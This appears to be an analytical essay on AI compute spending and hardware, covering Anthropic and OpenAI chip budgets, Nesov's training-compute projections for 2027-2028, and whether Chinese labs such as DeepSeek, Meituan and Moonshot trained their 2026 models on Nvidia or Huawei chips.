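Spending figures are more recent than the estimates for 2025. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. In 2025 Anthropic spent only 42% as much as OpenAI. At its latest quarterly rate, it would spend almost $40 billion a year, about 80% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend in 2026.

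That 80% probably overstates the size of Anthropic's fleet. Of the $9.9 billion it spent in the quarter, $5 billion went to short-term contracts, which cost much more than multiyear agreements for similar computing power (TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026)). If the short-term contracts cost 50% more, all the computing power Anthropic bought that quarter would have cost $8.2 billion at multiyear prices. The 80% also compares Anthropic's spending rate late in the year with OpenAI's average for the whole year.

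Anthropic's spending grew largely because customers wanted its models. When Anthropic (2026) announced a large TPU deal with Google and Broadcom, it said that its annualized revenue had risen from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion, and that it needed the capacity to serve this growth. When demand for a good model leads a lab to get more chips, a large fleet can still be evidence that the model is good, because labs with bad models would be less likely to have so many chips. But it's only evidence about models already on sale, which anyone can test directly. To predict how good the next model will be, we need to know how much of the new capacity the lab will use for research and training.

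### Why labs choose different chips

The three leading developers depend on different chip makers. Google trains mainly on its own TPUs, OpenAI has relied mostly on Nvidia, and Anthropic uses Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia chips. Money and availability influenced these choices more than how good a model each chip can produce.

A company that designs its own chips avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin and can pass some of the savings on to labs that rent from it. Only very large buyers can justify the cost of designing a chip, which is partly why Google, Amazon and Microsoft have their own and most AI labs don't. The benefits also come slowly. Google is the only big cloud company that gets most of its computing power from its own chips, while the others still rely mainly on Nvidia.

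Amazon owns a stake in Anthropic, so it gains as both an investor and a supplier when Anthropic uses its Trainium chips. It would have reason to offer Anthropic good terms even if another chip were slightly better. GeekWire reported that an increase in the stake's value added $9.5 billion to Amazon's profits in a single quarter. Amazon had also just opened an $11 billion data center complex where Claude runs on hundreds of thousands of Trainium2 chips. Microsoft was OpenAI's main cloud provider for years, partly because it had invested in the company.

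When computing power is scarce, labs use whatever chips they can get. In April 2026, Anthropic signed agreements with Amazon and Google for several gigawatts of additional capacity and began renting from CoreWeave, a cloud company that uses Nvidia chips. A month later it took over Colossus 1. Hourly GPU rental prices had risen by about 30% that year. OpenAI has also added suppliers, signing with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026.

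Each maker's chips need their own low-level code, so a lab that moves its training to a new kind of chip has to rewrite and test much of that code. Most AI researchers learn on Nvidia's chips and most public code runs on them, so a small lab usually has good reason to stay with Nvidia. A large lab can pay engineers to support several kinds of chip and then buy whichever is cheapest.

Top labs use chips from all three makers, so knowing which maker a US lab uses barely changes the probability that its next model is strong (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). The choice matters more when it limits a lab to systems with little memory, which can restrict the size of the models it serves. Being able to train on several kinds of chip may be a sign that a lab is well funded and has good engineers, but there are usually easier ways to learn that.

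### How two earlier forecasts turned out

In late 2024, when many people were asking whether larger training runs still paid off, Nesov predicted much larger runs for late 2026. He estimated that the largest models then in use had taken about 8 × 10^25 FLOP on 30,000 H100s. Labs were already moving to 100,000 H100s, which he counted as a threefold increase. The one-gigawatt sites under construction would have five times as many chips, 500,000 B200s, each 2.5 times as fast as an H100. He also allowed for runs 1.5 times as long. Together, these factors would increase training compute about 56-fold, to nearly 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

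The hardware part of this forecast was very accurate. By June 2026, Colossus 2 had at least 440,000 Blackwell processors and an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power. Nesov had also argued that companies would build such sites regardless of how their current training runs turned out, and they did build them.

Nesov's forecast for models seems to have been about a year too early. Leading labs don't publish their training compute, but Nesov now estimates that the largest 2026 models used about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly a quarter of his earlier figure, and he expects the first models trained on a gigawatt of chips in 2027. The sites reached a gigawatt only in the middle of 2026, which left little time to train and release a model by the end of the year. In late 2025, Nesov expected one site, Abilene, to reach a gigawatt by about summer 2026, but it was about half finished then.

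In the spring of 2026, OpenAI told investors in a memo that it had a large compute advantage over Anthropic. The newsletter writer taekim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, inferred that Anthropic would probably "pay a cost for underestimating the growth of AI compute demand". Quartz (2026) also reported on the memo, but noted that Anthropic had been gaining business customers and had 40% of US companies' AI spending, compared with 27% for OpenAI.

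taekim was right about the cost. Claude users ran into usage limits, and Anthropic had to rent chips at high short-term prices. It returned to an operating loss in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on those contracts (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). But anyone who expected OpenAI's models to pull ahead would have been wrong, since Fable 5.2 was at least level with OpenAI's best in November. In this case the number of chips was a better guide to a lab's service and finances than to the quality of its models.

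### A projection for 2027 and 2028

Nesov has extended his estimates to future models. He assumes that a leading lab will have 3 to 4 gigawatts of computing power at the end of 2026 and 10 gigawatts a year later, and that it will use about 30% of this to pretrain its largest model. He also assumes that each run lasts three months and that the chips average 40% of their peak FP8 speed.

| Year of model | Power used for pretraining | Training compute (FLOP) | Active parameters | Total parameters |
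|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 6 × 10^27 | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2 × 10^28 | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion |

He also assumes that only 200 trillion tokens of distinct training data exist. The 2027 model would ideally train on 350 trillion, so he has the lab repeat some data and make the model about 1.3 times as large as it would otherwise be. Total size jumps in 2028 because he expects Nvidia's next large racks, called Kyber, to have enough memory for models with 30 total parameters per active parameter, up from eight.

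Between 2026 and 2028, training compute grows 15-fold. Nesov thinks the higher ratio of total to active parameters doubles this gain and the shortage of data offsets part of it, leaving about a 20-fold increase in effective compute. He guesses that the 2028 model will improve on Anthropic's Mythos 5 about as much as Mythos 5 improved on Claude Sonnet 4.5. At 9 to 15 ECI points per tenfold increase, a 20-fold increase would add 12 to 20 points. The recent trend would add 26 points in two years, so even if Nesov is right about the hardware, a quarter to a half of that progress would have to come from other sources, such as better post-training.

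Several developments could prove the projection wrong, and outsiders could observe some of them:

- **Too little capacity.** A 3-gigawatt run would need chips worth about 3 million H100s. Epoch AI expected only two sites to be that large by January 2028, one in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and the other Meta's Hyperion. Other labs would have to train one model across several sites. If the leading labs are far below 10 gigawatts at the end of 2027, the 2028 figures are too high.
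- **Too little money.** Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The longer term is less certain. The world's annual spending on AI chips and data centers is already close to $1 trillion, and OpenAI and Anthropic can't keep growing faster than the whole industry once they use most of its chips.
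- **Late racks.** Nesov assumes that labs will have enough Kyber racks about a year after their release. His earlier estimate of the delay was longer, and on that basis he had expected these racks to make larger models practical only in 2029. If the earlier estimate is right, a model with 240 trillion parameters will come a year later than the table says, except perhaps at labs that can serve it on TPUs.
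- **Low prices.** With six times the active parameters of Mythos 5 and chips that do the same arithmetic at 1.8 times lower cost, he expects the 2028 model to cost about $33 per million input tokens, compared with $10 for Mythos 5. A much lower price for the best model of 2028 would suggest that it's smaller than he thinks, although the lab might also have accepted a lower profit.

Compute might not predict capability even if all the hardware arrives on time. If a lab with a tenth of the leaders' training compute matched their best models in 2028 without copying them, the sizes in the table might be correct but of little use for predicting which lab is ahead.

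## What have chips revealed about Chinese labs' models?

Chinese developers already provide a partial test of how far a lab can get with much less compute than the US leaders have, because several of them publish their models' weights and sizes. Three models from 2026 are especially informative. DeepSeek's V4 shows signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, though Huawei's chips also played some part in its history. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 without Nvidia's chips, and the model is good but clearly behind the best. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the frontier with a modest amount of compute, but its weights also match Blackwell.

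### Who said what about DeepSeek V4

In February 2026, two months before V4 came out, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, probably at a data center in Inner Mongolia. The official wouldn't say how the government knew, and DeepSeek didn't respond to Reuters' questions. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips. Unemployment Labs later matched both V4 models to Blackwell, so if the official meant traces in the weights, DeepSeek didn't remove them all.

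DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on April 24 and said it had optimized the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei said its whole line of Ascend supernodes, its name for its scale-up systems, was "fully adapted" to V4 for inference, according to the South China Morning Post. TrendForce (2026) adds that Huawei also offered example code for fine-tuning V4. Such code helps customers adapt the finished model, so it isn't evidence of how DeepSeek trained it. AI Proem's *Part 2* reports that Huawei did claim its chips had done part of the training for the smaller model, V4-Flash, but didn't specify which part.

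In June, a team that included Huawei post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, updating all 1.6 trillion parameters. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) describes the Shenzhen government social media post that the news came from. The other partners were universities and research institutes, and DeepSeek wasn't among them. The project is therefore evidence of what the 910C can do with a finished model, but not of how DeepSeek made V4.

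In July, someone leaked a transcript of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answering investors' questions. He reportedly said that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwells. He also said that he wanted to train more on domestic chips and expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. This suggests that DeepSeek was still waiting for the Huawei chips it wanted for training months after it released V4.

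DeepSeek may train its next model, V5, on Huawei chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relayed a November report from STAR Market Daily, a Chinese business news outlet, which cited unnamed industry sources. It gave neither the type of Ascend nor a date. Huawei's newest training chip, the 950DT, was not due until the fourth quarter of 2026, so a large run on it would probably take place in 2027. In September, people familiar with DeepSeek's order for at least 160,000 of these chips had said the company had no plans at the time to train on them. DeepSeek may have changed its plans, or one of the reports may be wrong.

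These statements about V4 can be reconciled. DeepSeek most likely pretrained both models on Blackwells and now serves them largely on Ascends. It may also have used Ascends for some of V4-Flash's post-training, which would make Huawei's claim true as well.

### What "trained on Huawei" can mean

A headline about a model "trained on Huawei" could mean that the model was pretrained on Huawei's chips or only fine-tuned on them for a few days. People sometimes also use the phrase for a model that uses the chips only for inference.

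Pretraining on Ascends would be the best evidence that DeepSeek could keep making larger models without Nvidia. The Shenzhen cluster was much too small for pretraining. According to Epoch AI, a 910C peaks at about 752 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit formats. At 30% utilization, 1,000 of them would take about 500 days to do the 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP of V4-Pro's pretraining.

If Liang's 16,000 chips were 910Cs, the same calculation gives 31 days. So DeepSeek's reported number of Huawei chips doesn't rule out that it pretrained V4-Pro on them. The evidence against that is the Blackwell fingerprint and Liang's remark about deliveries.

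Post-training is easier than pre-training to do on weaker chips. Most of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating answers, which many copies of the model can do independently, so one slow or broken chip doesn't hold up all the others. Fine-tuning is more demanding because the chips have to exchange updates at every step. But post-training can improve a model's capability a great deal, as the July update of V4-Flash showed. DeepSeek hasn't said which chips it used for that update, but if it used Ascends, they contributed a lot to the model even though its training began on Blackwells.

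Serving a model on Huawei's chips affects how many people can use it, but doesn't change its weights. When DeepSeek released V4, it said throughput would be a problem until the second half of the year, when it expected Huawei's Ascend 950 systems. Tech Buzz China estimates that 16,000 Ascends could process 3.1–4.8 trillion tokens a day if they served only V4-Pro, or 11–17 trillion if they served mostly V4-Flash. It puts DeepSeek's demand at 3–10 trillion, not counting the free chat service. Huawei's chips could therefore handle most of DeepSeek's traffic and leave capacity for post-training, as long as most customers used the smaller V4-Flash.

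### Calculating LongCat-2.0's training run

Meituan makes a much stronger claim for LongCat-2.0, which it released at the end of June 2026. It says it did all of the training, including the pretraining, on non-Nvidia chips. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the model card, gives an average of about 48 billion active parameters and more than 35 trillion training tokens, so the model is very similar to V4-Pro. The number of active parameters varies between 33 and 56 billion because some of LongCat's experts do no computation, and the model can send easy tokens to more of these.

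Meituan's launch post, quoted in *LongCat 2.0* (Nugraha, 2026), gives the number of chips as "over 50K". Tech Buzz China used these figures to estimate how long the training took, assuming the chips were similar to Huawei's Ascend 910B, which peaks at 376 trillion FLOP/s.

1. The model formula gives 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP.
2. At 30% utilization, one chip does about 9.7 × 10^18 useful FLOP a day, so the run needs about 1.03 million chip-days. The 30% comes from Huawei's own report of a well-tuned run on about 6,000 Ascends.
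3. Failures and restarts waste some of the time. Tech Buzz China assumes that between 40% and 75% of the time produced progress, and its central estimate is 1.7 million chip-days in all.
4. Spread over 50,000 chips, that takes about 33 days. The two extremes in step 3 give 52 and 28 days.

Meituan reports only "millions of accelerator-days". Taken literally, that means at least 2 million, or 40 days on 50,000 chips. The chips would then have averaged at most 16% of their peak speed over the whole run, less than half the share DeepSeek achieved when training V3 on H800s.

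The calculation shows that Meituan's account is feasible but can't confirm it, because Meituan supplied the chip count, the model's size and the amount of data. The company hasn't published the length of the run or the time it lost to failures, though it says training problems never forced it to return to an earlier version of the model. Unemployment Labs found no Nvidia fingerprint in the weights, which also fits Meituan's account, but it could have missed one.

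### Which chips Meituan used

The launch post doesn't name the chips' manufacturer. According to Nugraha, it doesn't call the chips Chinese either, but XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* reports that other official material calls them "domestic". The best clue is Meituan's remark that each device had significantly less memory than an H800, which has 80 GB. Tech Buzz China concludes that this excludes the Ascend 910C, with 128 GB, and the 950 series, with at least 112 GB. The 910B, with 64 GB, is consistent with Meituan's remark.

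But the 910C may fit as well. *StrataCL* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), written partly by Huawei engineers, explains that each 910C consists of two dies (pieces of silicon), each with its own 64 GB of memory, and counts processors by die in its experiments. If Meituan did the same, a "device" with 64 GB could be half a 910C. Meituan also says that its superpods have up to 48 machines, and *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes a Huawei system of 48 servers with eight 910Cs each. XYZ Labs reports that people in the Chinese AI community favor the 910C explanation for similar reasons.

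The estimate of 33 days is the same whether the 50,000 dies are separate 910Bs or the halves of 25,000 910Cs, because a 910C does twice as much arithmetic per second as a 910B. The estimate would change only if Meituan had 50,000 complete 910Cs, which could have finished in about 17 days. That is harder to reconcile with "millions of accelerator-days", because the chips would have averaged less than 8% of their peak speed if training had taken that many.

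50,000 910Bs can do about as much 16-bit arithmetic as 19,000 H100s. That's about 1% of the computing power that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, but it's a large cluster for a Chinese chip. In July 2025, Epoch AI wrote that all of Huawei's publicly disclosed training runs had used only several thousand Ascends.

### How good LongCat-2.0 is

Meituan compares LongCat-2.0 with leading US models on ten benchmarks. LongCat beats Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on three and loses on seven, including all three coding tests. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests changes to real software projects, LongCat scored 59.5, Opus 4.8 scored 69.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6. Meituan ran LongCat's tests itself and took many of the rivals' scores from their developers' reports, so small differences mean little. One of LongCat's three wins was on a benchmark that Meituan built.

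Independent tests place LongCat lower, near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, according to Tech Buzz China. Neither of those is among the best models. Nugraha reports that people who used LongCat for long coding tasks often found it dependable, but others found it weak at reasoning.

A comparison with V4-Pro suggests that Chinese chips don't produce weaker models. DeepSeek's April preview of V4-Pro scored 72.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a command-line test, and LongCat scored 70.8. The two models have nearly the same size and training compute, but V4-Pro was probably pretrained on about 2,000 Blackwells and LongCat on 50,000 much slower Chinese chips. A single benchmark, run under different conditions, can't settle the matter. Still, the close scores are what one would expect if the type of chip affects the cost and difficulty of a training run but has little effect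 on the finished model.

### How many Ascends equal one Nvidia chip

Liang's ratio of four Huawei chips to one Blackwell is reasonable for serving models but much too favorable to Huawei for training. Tech Buzz China's estimates compare Nvidia's GB300 with recent Ascend chips, mainly the 950DT.

| Measure | Ascends per GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth (950DT) | About 2 |
| Arithmetic speed in comparable formats (950DT) | About 5 |
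| Inference | 3–5 |
| Training | 8–10 |

For inference, where memory bandwidth matters most, Tech Buzz China puts the 950DT alone at about three to one. Training depends more on arithmetic, where the ratio is five to one. The ratio for training is higher still, which implies that Ascend clusters turn only 50–60% as much of their peak speed into training progress as GB300 clusters do. Tech Buzz China attributes this gap to slower communication, failures and recovery time.

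The ratios come from a model of how the systems behave, and actual performance can change quickly. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a hundredfold improvement in 26 days in tests of V4's inference on several makers' chips. Better software was presumably the main reason. If Huawei's software improves faster than Nvidia's, the ratios will shrink.

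Price makes Ascends more attractive for inference. In a recent comparison, Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei also links more chips together. On paper, its system of 384 910Cs does about 1.6 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as a rack of 72 GB300s, although each 910C is less than a third as fast as a GB300.

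### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), acknowledges that the model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the best US models of the time, but reports that it beat the others Moonshot tested. Outside evaluators largely agreed. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that developers in blind tests by the company Arena preferred K3 to every leading US model for front-end coding, and that K3 tied with Sol in the broader text ranking. The Kimi Team's technical report, *Kimi K3*, cites the model's fourth-place ranking on Artificial Analysis' index.

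K3 was weaker at advanced science. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 56% with tools, compared with 58% for Sol and 63% for Fable 5. K3 was near the frontier in July but no longer is, because US labs have since released stronger models.

Moonshot hasn't published the number of training tokens. Tech Buzz China assumes 35 trillion, the same as for LongCat. With K3's 104 billion active parameters, the formula gives

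6 × 104 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Tech Buzz China gives a figure about 10% higher, 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and doesn't explain the difference. The assumed number of tokens matters more. The result would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP with 20 trillion tokens and 3.1 × 10^25 with 50 trillion. All of these figures are far below Nesov's estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026, which is about 60 times the central figure for K3.

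The launch post doesn't name the training chips either. According to its footnotes, Moonshot ran some of its benchmarks on Nvidia's H20, a Hopper chip made less powerful to comply with US export rules. An outsider who took this as a clue to the training chips would have guessed Hopper, but the fingerprint later pointed to Blackwell.

### Compute and results side by side

The table compares K3 with the other Chinese models. The figure for V4-Flash is based on 32 trillion tokens and the 13 billion active parameters given in BestHub's *DeepSeek V4 & Huawei Ascend 950PR*.

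| Model | Likely pretraining chips | Pretraining compute (10^25 FLOP) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash-0731 | Blackwell | 0.25 | 82.7 |
| V4-Pro, April preview | Blackwell | 0.97 | 72.1 |
| LongCat-2.0 | Ascend 910B or 910C | 1.0 | 70.8 |
| Kimi K3 | Blackwell | 2.2 (tokens assumed) | 88.3 |

K3 used about 2.2 times as much compute as LongCat. At the rates measured on Meta's Llama models, that would add three to five points on the ECI, or three to five months of frontier progress. K3's lead on Terminal-Bench, where it failed 12% of the tasks and LongCat failed 29%, looks larger than that, but Moonshot tested K3 with its own coding software, which may have helped. V4-Flash also beat LongCat easily with a quarter of LongCat's compute, after DeepSeek gave V4-Flash more post-training for this kind of task.

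Better design explains some of K3's success. Moonshot reports that K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2, because of changes in structure, training methods and data. If so, matching K3 using K2's methods would have taken about 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. On the Llama slopes, the improvement corresponds to four to six ECI points.

LongCat's designers worked around their hardware in a similar way. They moved 135 billion parameters into a table of common word sequences, which takes memory but very little arithmetic. They also arranged communication to suit the superpods, which Meituan says raised pretraining speed by about 30%.

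### Does China's compute gap predict weaker models?

Epoch AI argues that Huawei won't close the gap with Nvidia this decade. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's estimated output, which equals 23 million H100s. The main shortage is in high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI also expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

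These are estimates of computing power, and using them to forecast models' performance requires a further assumption. If US labs had only Nvidia's output for 2026 and Chinese labs had only Huawei's, the US labs would have 26 times as much compute. If both also used it in the same way, that advantage would correspond to 13 to 21 ECI points on the Llama slopes, or 12 to 20 months of progress at the frontier. DeepSeek estimated that V4 was only three to six months behind in reasoning, and K3 also seems to have been closer than this calculation would suggest. But both companies appear to have trained on Blackwells, so neither model shows what a lab could do with Huawei's chips alone.

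K3 shows that Huawei's chips could supply enough compute to train a model near the mid-2026 frontier. Tech Buzz China estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pretrain a model like K3 in 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146. The same number of GB300s would take about five days. The final run may use a fifth or less of the compute needed to develop such a model, so the whole project could occupy the 50,000 Ascends for more than seven months. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, enough for about ten such projects a year if the chips did nothing else.

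At the same rate, all 320,000 chips working together would need about 14 months for a run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, the scale of the largest US runs. If models trained at that scale turn out to be much better than K3, Chinese labs couldn't match them on Huawei's current output, however well the chips worked.

So the dispute is largely about whether clever design can keep making up for such a large difference in scale. Tech Buzz China thinks export controls may increasingly shape how Chinese developers design their models without determining whether they can build them. LongCat and K3 both support this view. But US labs can adopt most of the same improvements. Moonshot published K3's weights and structure, so a competitor with 60 times the compute can copy what works and apply it at a larger scale. Finding new improvements also requires chips for experiments, and Chinese labs have fewer. Chinese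 labs can, however, borrow from US labs by distilling their models.

LongCat is also weaker evidence of Chinese self-sufficiency than the word "domestic" implies. A teardown of the 910C found processor dies from Taiwan's TSMC and South Korean memory, and TSMC probably made many of the 910B's dies too. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign parts in 2026. Later chips will depend more on Chinese factories, so Meituan's run doesn't show that Huawei can supply many more clusters like it.

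No publicly known model close to the frontier has been pretrained on Chinese chips. V5 could be the first if DeepSeek trains it on Ascends. A strong V5 would count against the view that Huawei's chips will hold Chinese models back, if outsiders could confirm which chips DeepSeek used for pretraining. A late or disappointing V5 would be harder to interpret, because unreliable software could delay a run even if DeepSeek had plenty of chips.
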